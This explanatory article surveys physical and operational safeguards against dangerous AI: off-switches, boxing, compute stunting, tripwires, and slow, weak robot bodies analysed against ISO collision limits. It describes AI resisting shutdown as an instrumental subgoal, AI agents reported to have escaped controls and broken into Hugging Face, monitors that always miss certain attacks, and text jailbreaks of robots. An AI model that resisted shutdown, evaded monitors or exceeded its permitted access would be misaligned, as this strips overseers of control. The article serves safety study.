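# Physical and operational safeguards proposed against dangerous AI: slow and weak bodies, isolation, supervision, off-switches and overwriting code

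## What the safeguards are and what they must withstand

Physical and operational safeguards against dangerous AI limit how fast and how hard an AI's body can move, how much computing power it has, and which machines and people it can reach. They also determine who can stop it. Their proponents worry about misaligned AI, whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended, and most of all about superintelligent AI, which would far outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. As far as anyone knows, no superintelligent AI exists. Eight safeguards are proposed often, and each serves a different purpose.

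- Slow movement gives a person time to step aside, or to hit a stop button, before a robot does any damage.
- A weak body limits the force of a blow, and also what the robot can lift, break or force open.
- Limited computing power keeps an AI from thinking much faster than its keepers or running many copies of itself.
- Isolation from networks keeps an AI from attacking other computers or moving itself onto them.
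- Separation from other AIs keeps several systems from pooling their abilities in a plan that none of them could carry out alone.
- Supervised engineering, the rule that an AI may design or build machines, software or other AIs only while people check the work, keeps it from making tools or successors free of its own limits.
- An off-switch out of the AI's reach keeps it from carrying on once people have decided to stop it.
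- Overwriting its code keeps a fault or a hostile goal from coming back when people start the machine again. In a neural network this includes the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training sets and that determine what the network does.

Proposals usually combine several such measures, often with attempts to give the machine good intentions. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, an appendix to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess reports that some transhumanist and futurist thinkers would install failsafe programs to shut down a machine that gets out of control. They would also irreversibly engineer some morality into it and bind it with rules like the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot fiction. Only the shutdown program is among the safeguards covered here. Alexey Turchin (2021) focuses more on such safeguards in *Catching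 Treacherous Turn*, where he gathers every idea he can find for confining an AI and combines them into a single design based on principles from nuclear safety engineering. He offers this design only as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous AIs.

### From Turing's power switch to Bostrom's two kinds of control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who died in 1954, raised the idea of an off-switch for thinking machines. He remarked that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species feel greatly humbled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the passage in a 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and adds that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. The passage itself is less definite, since Turing thought people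 should feel humbled even if the switch worked.

Later writers doubted the off-switch more openly. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", and concluded that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into them. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge considered confinement. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts that he imagined a prisoner who thinks millions of times faster than its captors and could easily come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

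The idea of a simple off-switch is still around. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Trump as saying that people will always have something to stop the robots, "a little gear". Axios countered that no such button exists. A company can turn off a single server, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers at once.

Much of the later literature uses vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the goal its behaviour serves. All eight safeguards on the list belong to capability control, and three of Bostrom's four methods of capability control largely overlap with them. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) reproduces his definitions. Boxing, or confinement,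 lets the system affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel". Stunting limits its cognitive abilities, for instance by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly secret, that trigger a shutdown when they detect dangerous activity.

Bostrom's remaining method, incentives, fits the heading less well. The philosopher John Danaher, who discussed the book in a series of posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found it hard to distinguish from motivation selection. In the version that interested Danaher most, the AI values only certain secret strings of numbers. Its keepers make these tokens in advance, store them safely, and destroy them if the AI ever tries to take them. The first token yields 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can ever get, the next yields 99% of what is left, and so on. If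 misbehaving always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating brings that risk below 1%, the AI does better to cooperate. All the tokens after the next one are together worth only 1% of the remaining satisfaction, so a long plot could gain the AI very little. Bostrom was unsure that this would work. The AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or consider that they could be replaced, and take precautions that are dangerous to everyone else.

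Motivation selection includes writing values or rules directly into the AI, giving it goals so modest that it has little reason to interfere with the wider world, telling it how to work out what people value, and starting from a mind that already has decent motives and making it smarter. According to *Superintelligence 14*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought developers should ask which combination of safeguards suits the situation rather than pick just one. For example, an AI with modest goals could be kept in a box, where it would be confined and have no wish to get out.

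He did rank the two kinds, however. Developers have to put either of them in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may hold a decisive advantage over them. Capability control is also temporary. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's digest of the book's twelfth chapter, argues that nobody can restrain a superintelligence forever, so people must try to get it to adopt the right values. Limits on ability can protect developers while they work on that. The reading group's notes on the earlier chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, add an argument about competitors. A boxed or stunted AI stays under control, but somebody less careful may build an unrestrained one that overtakes it. Boxing is therefore much like a slowdown in research, which helps for a while but doesn't solve the problem. The notes then partly withdraw this argument, because a controlled AI might turn out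 to be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

Some writers doubt that the limits must fail. The same notes quote the science writer Brian Clegg, who liked the book but thought Bostrom had neglected basic ways of cutting the power, up to shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. They also quote Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. As far as Kelly could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. That no longer holds, because in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI rebuilt its emergency procedures afterwards. The rest of Kelly's argument, that people can correct machines as they go, holds only if the machines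 don't resist correction.

### Why a machine might resist

Russell's best-known illustration is a robot sent out for coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he supposes that fetching coffee is the robot's sole directive. The robot can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch makes success more likely, as does getting rid of anyone who might interfere. The robot has no fear of death, but staying switched on helps it fetch the coffee, as it would help with almost any other goal. The same reasoning applies to the other safeguards, because more computing power or a way past a locked door would also help with most tasks.

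Reinforcement learning agents, an existing class of AI systems, learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Laurent Orseau, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, said in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) that if such an agent expects a reward and can predict a shutdown, "it will try to resist so as to get its reward".

Sceptics think this wrongly attributes human nature to machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has argued that AIs will not have a self-preservation instinct or feel jealousy unless people build these in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who tell disaster stories about AI are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Michael Shermer (2017), who edits a sceptics' magazine, takes up Pinker's point and calls the comparison between natural and artificial intelligence a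 false analogy, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate and no similar process has shaped computer programs.

Russell replies that the drive will appear even if nobody builds it in, as a subgoal of whatever objective the machine has. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since LeCun denies that the machine would have an instinct to resist, while Russell claims only that it would calculate that resisting serves its goal. That calculation leads to resistance only if the machine pursues its goal by planning ahead, its picture of the world includes the switch and the people near it, and it can interfere in a way that harms the goal less than a shutdown would. A machine that lacks any of these, such as a coffee machine, will not resist. The sceptics are therefore right that intelligence alone does not produce resistance, but Russell is also right that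 leaving out the emotions does not protect against a capable planner with a fixed goal.

How well an off-switch works also depends on the machine's design. Orseau and his colleagues found that some learning algorithms already tolerate interruption and that engineers can adapt others fairly easily, though they could not say whether this holds for all. Russell would go further and build machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore benefit from letting people stop them. Bess (2022) discusses this proposal, which Russell calls "humble AI", in *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*. It is a form of motivation selection, and if it worked, the off-switch would have much less to withstand.

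### Three opponents and three tests

A safeguard can be very effective against one kind of threat and useless against another, and much of the disagreement about AI safeguards arises because people have different threats in mind.

The mildest threat the safeguards must withstand is a malfunctioning machine. A robot arm with a bad sensor may swing at a worker, but it will not try to get past its safety fence. Engineers can list the ways such a machine fails and set its speed and strength accordingly.

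An adversary about as able as people looks for gaps in the safeguards and can try whatever a skilled hacker or con artist would try. That is already a severe test. Russell noted in 2016 that nobody had yet invented a firewall, a barrier that lets through only permitted network traffic, that is secure against ordinary humans. But such an adversary also makes mistakes and leaves traces. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents got into Hugging Face. The essay *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* grants that a superintelligence could probably prevent people from pressing an off-button, but still calls the button potentially invaluable against a lesser AI.

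Nobody has observed an adversary far more capable than people, so arguments about one rest on inference. Russell argues that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligence than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, by just putting stones on the right squares. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues more cautiously that nobody should expect security measures that people have already defeated to hold against something smarter. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) goes further and argues from the theory of computation that complete containment is impossible. Physical limits would still apply to a superintelligence. A robot whose motors are too weak to force a door can't force it however well it plans, though a very capable planner might find a way to reach its goal without using the door.

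The first question about any safeguard is which route to harm it blocks. A weak body doesn't stop an AI that does harm by sending messages, and an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world, doesn't stop one that persuades its keeper to act for it. Some routes are easy to overlook. In an IEET commentary, Danaher retells Bostrom's worry that a sealed computer could produce radio waves by running its processors, so its keepers would need a metal enclosure to block them. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of that before someone pointed it out.

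The next question is whether the safeguard holds against each of the three opponents, and the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, which leaves 12 that it caught only some of the time. Such a monitor will often catch a clumsy or repetitive offender, but it offers very little protection against one that can work out which attacks it always misses.

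The last test is how much usefulness the safeguard sacrifices, which Bess considers decisive. He argues that people can either build machines with rigid limits, which are partly controllable but of limited use, or build autonomous ones, which are worth far more but will eventually find their way around the controls. Russell similarly objects that sealing an AI in to answer questions "means giving up on superintelligent robots". Bostrom saw a narrower version of the problem in stunting, since an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicap.

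Bess's either-or is probably too stark, because plenty of valuable work needs neither a strong arm nor an open network connection, and a limit that makes a warehouse robot useless may not affect a chess program at all. But how much a safeguard limits a system also affects whether the safeguard stays in place. Bostrom expected some sponsors to refuse to box a system because boxing would make it less useful, and he thought that developers whose tripwires kept halting their project might lose patience and undermine the tripwires.

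## Robots built slow and weak: Tesla's Optimus and the limits set for factory robots

In August 2021 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, who had already voiced fears about what AI might do to civilisation, announced a humanoid robot called the Tesla Bot, or Optimus. Tesla had no robot to show that day, only a person dancing in a robot suit. Gawker's *Tesla to Build Robot Designed to Have Its Ass Kicked* quotes Musk's promise that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". The robot would stand 5 feet 8 inches tall, weigh 125 pounds (57 kg) and move at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk speaks again about the Optimus robot* gives its maximum load as 44 pounds (20 kg).

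In April 2022, Musk promised "no Terminator-style stuff". Quartz reported that he also planned quick commands to deactivate the robot and a chip that nobody could update remotely. When an interviewer pressed him about the risk of fleets of Tesla robots in people's homes, he admitted that he had no certain answer.

Five miles per hour is a slow jog, faster than people normally walk. A healthy adult can keep up that pace for a while, but would have to notice the robot in time and run to escape it. A toddler or a frail person could neither outrun nor overpower a 57 kg machine.

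### How fast and heavy humanoids have become

Customers cannot yet test whether Optimus is as slow and weak as promised. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk has delayed customer deliveries because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI.

The only figures for the third generation of Optimus come from the press. MeteoWeb's *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (2026) describes a presentation at a Shanghai trade fair in March and gives a weight of 57 kg, a walking speed of 12 km/h (7.5 mph) and about eight hours of work per battery charge. But six months later, Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) described images that had surfaced before any unveiling, so the March figures may not be Tesla's. If they are right, Tesla has kept the weight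 Musk announced, but the robot walks 50% faster than the 5 mph he announced. MeteoWeb also reports that the robot is 22% lighter than before, which implies that the previous version weighed about 73 kg (161 pounds), well over the promised 125 pounds.

Other makers have built much faster machines. In 2026 a humanoid finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. It averaged 25 km/h (15.6 mph), three times Musk's limit. In *AI robots can go rogue*, the Oxford researcher Barez (2026) notes that the robot followed a track mapped beforehand, ran in its own lane, and had a human support crew in case something broke. The race is therefore poor evidence that a robot could chase somebody through a crowd or a furnished house. The progress since 2025 is harder to dismiss, because the time that year was over two and a half hours,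 an average of at most 5.2 mph. Musk's limit was roughly the speed a humanoid could sustain over a long race in 2025.

Most humanoids are also heavier than the Optimus of 2021. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, collected data on more than 160 models and found that they averaged 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. Some newer machines weigh close to 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. The two-legged 4NE1 from the German company Neura weighs 176 pounds (80 kg).

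Strength is harder to compare, partly because a useful robot needs so much of it. Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, lifts packages of up to 16 kg at one customer's site. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that a robot could badly injure someone by hitting their throat with a fraction of the force it needs to carry a 22 kg tote. A robot too weak to cause that injury would also be too weak for warehouse work. Some makers do build weaker robots. Brad Porter, who heads the robot company Cobot, told the Journal that its wheeled machines move at walking speed and have no crushing grip, which is enough for pushing hospital carts and sorting parts.

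### The rules for factory robots

Manufacturers have much more experience with robot arms than with humanoids. For a long time they used cages and light barriers to keep people away from the arms. Over the past two decades they have added lighter "collaborative" robots that work outside these barriers and may touch people. The main international standard for both kinds is ISO 10218, whose first part covers the robot and whose second covers its installation in a workplace. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the new edition, which took nearly eight years to produce and absorbs ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that first set limits for contact between robots and people.

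IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the main requirements. Every installation needs an emergency stop, a button or signal that halts the machine at once when someone is in danger. It also needs a protective stop, which a device such as a light barrier triggers, and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, a little over half a mile per hour. Very weak robots form a separate class with lighter requirements for their control systems, because they can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard. This class applies Musk's idea more strictly, and the vast majority of industrial robots are too strong to qualify. Since September 2026 the EU has recognised the new edition under its machinery law, so regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the corresponding safety requirements.

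A robot without a fence can comply in two main ways. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people nearby, and the robot slows or stops as they approach. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure must stay below a limit for each part of the person's body. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, covers the second method in its guidance on collaborative robots.

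The contact limits come largely from research on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. These results give a limit for sustained contact, such as when a robot traps a hand against a table. The specification allows at least twice as much for a knock that lasts less than half a second, although the Mainz tests did not include such knocks. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested over 100 people with a pendulum and with slow pinching, and calculated limits for both.

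The new edition also uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tools, load and task, and no longer for a robot by itself. An arm with rounded edges may stay well within the limits until someone fits it with a pointed tool, which concentrates the same force on a smaller area of skin.

### Why 5 mph is too fast for a collision

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit for the robot by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, is the part of the robot's mass involved in the collision, and the other, m_H, is the corresponding part of the person's mass. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the flesh between them.

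When the robot hits at speed v, the flesh compresses until robot and body part are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its highest, and the energy stored in the flesh is

½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the combined effective mass. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. If F is the largest force the rules permit, the two energies are equal at the highest permitted speed, and so

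v = F/√(μk).

Estimating the effective masses takes some judgement. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification counts it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, because a standing person can't pull the leg back without moving the whole body. For the robot, the specification adds the load to half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

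Suppose, then, that an unloaded 57 kg robot walks into somebody's chest. Its effective mass is 28.5 kg. For the chest, assume an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 for a brief knock. These are working values for illustration. Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a reference page for engineers, advises them to take the actual force limits from the current standard. The combined effective mass is then 28.5 × 40 / 68.5, or 16.6 kg, and the permitted speed is

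280 / √(16.6 × 25,000) = 0.43 metres per second,

which is about 1 mph. Musk's 5 mph is 2.24 metres per second, about five times as fast. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the blow would carry more than 25 times the permitted energy.

The permitted speed stays well below 5 mph under other plausible assumptions. The softest regions Inmotion lists, the abdomen and the larynx, have a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre. Even if the chest were that soft, the permitted speed would only rise to 0.69 metres per second, or 1.5 mph. A 20 kg load would lower the original result to 0.38 metres per second. If the person can't recoil because their back is against a wall, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the robot's mass alone in place of μ. With that change and the limit for sustained contact, the speed falls to 0.17 metres per second. A robot could weigh only about 1.3 kg if it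 were to hit a chest at 5 mph and stay within the limit for brief contact.

| | Metres per second | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 57 kg robot pressing a chest against a wall (calculated limit) | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Reduced speed under ISO 10218 (maximum) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 57 kg robot knocking a chest that can recoil (calculated limit) | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Musk's figure for Optimus, 2021 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| Press figure for Optimus, 2026 | 3.33 | 7.5 |
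| Half-marathon robot, 2026 (average) | 6.97 | 15.6 |

The calculated limits are approximate. They mark roughly where pain begins, so a faster blow will hurt but may not injure. The rule of counting half the robot's mass was also meant for arms on a fixed base. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious but missed a real hazard in certain arm positions. Prather and Keller consider the right contact limits for humanoids completely unknown. So 0.43 metres per second is not a speed limit that Tesla would have to meet. Still, a fivefold gap is too large for the approximations to explain. Being able to outrun a robot doesn't make a collision with it safe, and the people it hits will mostly be those who didn't see it coming in time to run.

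### When an emergency stop makes the robot fall

On an ordinary factory robot, the emergency stop cuts the power and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if somebody cuts the power while it is walking, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Locking the joints doesn't solve this, because a robot frozen in mid-step will often topple too.

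A robot can be more dangerous when it falls than when it walks into someone. If an 80 kg robot such as Neura's topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules. That is roughly six times the 100 joules it carries when walking at 1.6 metres per second (3.6 mph); at Musk's 5 mph it would carry about 200. The floor and the robot's own joints would absorb much of the energy of the fall. If a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall fell like a felled tree, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second (16 mph). Limiting the robot's walking speed would not prevent this, because gravity accelerates the fall.

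Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call the problem the "fail-passive gap". Conventional machine safety relies on machines becoming harmless when they lose power. In a reference system by Siemens, where they work, two switches cut the power, and engineers can calculate that this part will fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. A walking robot has no such part. Its safe state is standing still in balance, which depends on its control software, and nobody has yet established how often that software fails.

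To test how far existing methods reach, Ding and colleagues put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres and guarded the open side with a light curtain. When somebody breaks the beam, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless stop command, and the robot comes to a balanced halt. In the worst case this takes about 1.1 seconds, including up to a second for the robot to stop moving. A robot at 5 mph would cover 2.5 metres in that time, nearly the length of the workspace. The researchers also cut the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped without falling in all twelve trials. That is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show a failure rate anywhere near as low as that of power switches. Stopping too abruptly can throw the robot off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop.

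Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a separate controller for emergency stops on the same model of robot. Two further networks estimate whether the robot can still stop upright. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot stops trying to stand and damps its joints as it falls. In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, starting from postures and movements not used in training. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but the robot's limit for recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. Musk's 5 mph (about 2.2 metres per second) falls just inside that range. Over 6,000 stops failed, which is far too many for a safety device near people, although the starting positions included deliberately varied human movements that a factory robot would rarely need.

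Manufacturers have tried to make falls less dangerous or less likely. Velagapudi suggests that Digit could put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. Neura's founder, David Reger, says 4NE1 will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the problem by using wheels and putting the battery in the base. Prather and Keller mention soft contact points and airbags. They also describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. When someone enters it, the robot would keep both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from them. For now, many working humanoids, including Digit, stay behind barriers. The makers who spoke to the Journal knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, but this is weak evidence of safety because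 so few of these machines work among people.

ISO is preparing an international standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It lists the standard as a committee draft under review. According to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the working group, wants the standard to set the goal and let designers choose the method. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to an Optimus in someone's home. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Under that standard, designers should minimise the danger of overturning, but according to Prather and Keller it does not cover robots that balance themselves.

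The standard-setters are working on malfunctioning robots, for which a controlled stop is clearly better than a fall. But a controlled stop depends on the software that runs the robot. In the Siemens trial, the stop command arrived on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, alongside the balancing software, so a misaligned AI that had taken over that computer could ignore the command. Cutting the power would still work, as long as nobody was close enough for the robot to fall on them.

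### What a weak body does against a superintelligent AI

A weak body still has some value against a superintelligent AI, because planning can't make its motors stronger. A robot that can lift only 20 kg can't carry off an adult, and any fit person who sees it coming can outrun one limited to 5 mph. A person running at 10 mph gains more than two metres on it every second, which may be enough to get behind a locked door or cut the power from a distance. It won't be enough in a long chase with nowhere to go, because the person will tire while the robot may have hours of battery left.

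The limits also help before anybody knows whether the AI is hostile. Most harm from robots will probably come from faults and misunderstandings, and a slow, light machine does less damage whatever the cause. If a weak robot misbehaves early on, its makers could survive and learn from the warning.

But limiting a robot's speed and strength only prevents harm that it does by force. A superintelligent AI could work through computer networks, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, or it could earn or steal money and pay people to act for it.

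Even the harm that a robot does with its own hands can require little strength. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so no limit on speed or force can prevent one and allow the other. In tests with colleagues in the United States, he used text alone to get AI-controlled robots past their safety training. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as places to put an explosive device. Delivering one would not have required strength or speed. Gravity can also add the force that motors lack. A 20 kg load that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 290 joules, nearly three times the energy of the 80 kg robot at a walk.

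Musk's promise is even weaker against several robots, since he spoke of overpowering only one. Five robots that can each lift 20 kg could together lift 100 kg if a single AI coordinated them, and two or three could hold a person whom one could not. Morgan Stanley's researchers expect a billion humanoids by 2050, according to the Journal. Their forecast may be far too high, but a safeguard for household robots should not depend on people meeting them one at a time.

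### Which weaknesses are mechanical

Whether a robot promised to be slow and weak would stay that way under a hostile AI depends on what enforces the limits. An AI can't change the robot's weight, motor size, gearing, battery capacity or arm padding by rewriting code. Somebody would have to replace the parts, and if the AI could direct another robot to do so, the limits would be only as reliable as the supervision of that work.

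Software or a safety controller sets most of the limits that factories use near people, including the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second, the force at which an arm stops, the distance at which it slows down and the zones it may not enter. The walking speed of a humanoid is usually a setting too. When Long and colleagues trained their robot, the command to its walking software included a speed of up to 3 metres per second. Musk said that Optimus would be slow "mechanically", which suggests a limit in the hardware, but if the press figures are right, its speed has since gone up by half at the same weight. New motors or a changed setting could explain the increase, but only motors too weak to go faster would hold back an AI that controlled the software.

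A mechanical speed limit is also harder to build into a walking robot than into a cart. A biped that stumbles has to swing a leg forward quickly to catch itself, so its legs probably need to move faster than ordinary walking requires. Motors too slow for running might also be too slow to prevent a fall. The legs must also be strong enough to lift the robot as well as its load. A designer who wants a robot whose hardware makes it weak would therefore do better with wheels, a low centre of mass and small arm motors, like the machines that Porter and Dexmate describe.

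Engineers can place a separate safety controller between the AI's software and the motors, but how separate it should be is disputed. Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Nvidia, which makes chips for robots, has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who works on robotics there, argues that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. His argument is a good one for preventing accidents, because a controller that interprets the scene can avoid needless stops and may detect dangers that a simple sensor misses. But if the AI is a capable adversary, the connection is a weakness, since it gives the AI a way to mislead or attack the controller.

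Limits set in software are also more convenient, because the robot then has to slow down only when its sensors detect a person nearby. To make the safe contact speed hold even against a hostile AI, a maker would have to build it into the motors, and the robot would then take 23 seconds to cross a ten-metre room, even an empty one.

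## Slowing an AI's thinking by limiting its hardware

Engineers can weaken a robot's computer as well as its motors, and a weak computer would also restrain an AI that has no body. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) develop this idea in some detail in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. They want to hold such a machine at or below the level of an average person by giving it the limits of a human mind.

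The press already used "artificial stupidity" for the mistakes that programmers deliberately build into chatbots and video games. For instance, a computer opponent could hit the player with every shot, but designers make it miss the first one to keep the player happy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to use artificial stupidity as a safety measure.

### Which human limits to copy

They start with storage. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, and at one bit per synapse they estimate that it can store at most 10^15 bits. They set a far lower cap for an AI, because software might store information much more concisely than a brain does. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, since the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes and an AI that held all of it would have "direct access to all human knowledge".

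They would prefer a much smaller memory of about 10 million bits, a figure they take from Turing, but they seem to have misread him. In the 1950 passage they quote, Turing guessed that a machine might need up to a billion bits to pass for a person in conversation. He mentioned 10 million only as what the technology of his day could provide. Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, enough for about 600,000 weights at the usual 16 bits each, while even small language models now have billions.

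The other caps concern speed and attention:

- People can keep about seven items in mind at once. The AI's working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in its long-term store, and it would retrieve data more slowly than a person does.
- The brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, so the AI would have to wait about as long.
- People decide more slowly when they have more options. Under a rule called Hick's law, the time rises in line with the information content of the choice, which is log₂ n for n equally likely options. An AI built this way would pause three times as long over eight options as over two.
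- The AI could perform no more operations per second than a brain does.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy decided against copying the brain's clock speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion cycles a second, but the brain does far more in parallel. A conventional computer slowed to the speed of neurons might be unable to think in real time.

They also doubt that hardware caps are enough. An AI no faster than a person could still have much better ideas, and one with an internet connection could rent more computing power. So they would forbid the AI to rewrite its own code, log how much computing each task uses, and build in human biases. They think the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take, would prevent the AI from successfully planning a takeover. This is hard to believe, because people with the same bias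 have carried out many coups. They also argue that an AI of merely human intelligence could not persuade anyone to change its code, but human con artists persuade people to do worse things.

### Stunting and the simpler proposals

Bostrom's stunting, which is not modeled on the human mind, can restrict an AI's data as well as its hardware. Danaher's IEET commentary gives the example of an AI that receives facts only about peptide chemistry. Bostrom thought restricting data was unreliable, because a narrow set of data may imply a good deal about other subjects, and a very capable AI could work out more by reasoning alone. Hardware is easier to restrict because the AI's keepers can at least count the chips.

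The post *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, which was on the forum LessWrong by September 2015, questions the need to build a superintelligent AI at all. People control the computer, so they can give the AI slower processors and less memory, or limit the size of its neural network. To find out how much computing power the AI needs, they could start with very little and run it again with more each time until it solves the problem.

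The post also suggests making the AI itself want to use little computing power. Its goal would be to find, as quickly as possible, a plan with a 90% chance of success, and then stop. This is motivation selection rather than a hardware limit, and the post admits that it could fail because the AI might offer as its plan a slightly altered copy of its own code, without the restriction. When commenters asked why a plan that takes little thought should be safer, the reply was that a less powerful mind could have come up with it too. That is some reassurance, though quick, stupid plans can also be destructive.

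### The time that slowness buys

The best argument for slowing an AI is that people would have time to notice what it is doing and stop it. Wilks (2019) cites Bostrom's point that a fast enough mind would experience the outside world in slow motion. According to *Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons. An AI that thought only a thousand times faster than its keepers would do nearly 17 hours of thinking in the minute it takes one of them to read an alert, but only a minute's worth if it were slowed to human speed.

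A smaller reduction could help too. OpenAI thinks its present monitoring would have given a day or more of warning about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If those agents had run at a tenth of their speed, that might have become ten days or more. The real gain would probably be smaller, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other computers to respond.

A less capable AI is also less likely to defeat the other safeguards, for example by finding a flaw in a firewall or a way to manipulate the people supervising it. Like a weak motor, a small computer imposes a limit that the AI can't remove by rewriting code.

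But slowing an AI down does little to limit the quality of its thinking. Wilks points out that very fast calculators have existed for decades without anybody considering them intelligent. Conversely, an AI that reasons much better than people could remain dangerous at a modest speed, particularly if its keepers don't recognise its plans when they see them.

### No known safe level

Nobody knows how much computing power is safe. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite one estimate that about 100 million instructions per second would reproduce everything a brain does, and another, a billion times higher, that the brain performs up to 10^17 operations per second. They acknowledge that even an exact count would not establish a safe limit, because evolution did not make the brain an efficient computer and an AI might do more with fewer operations.

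"Human level" may not be a single level. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that an AI of medium power will do better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats every grandmaster, and a hardware cap low enough to prevent that would leave too little computing power for almost anything else.

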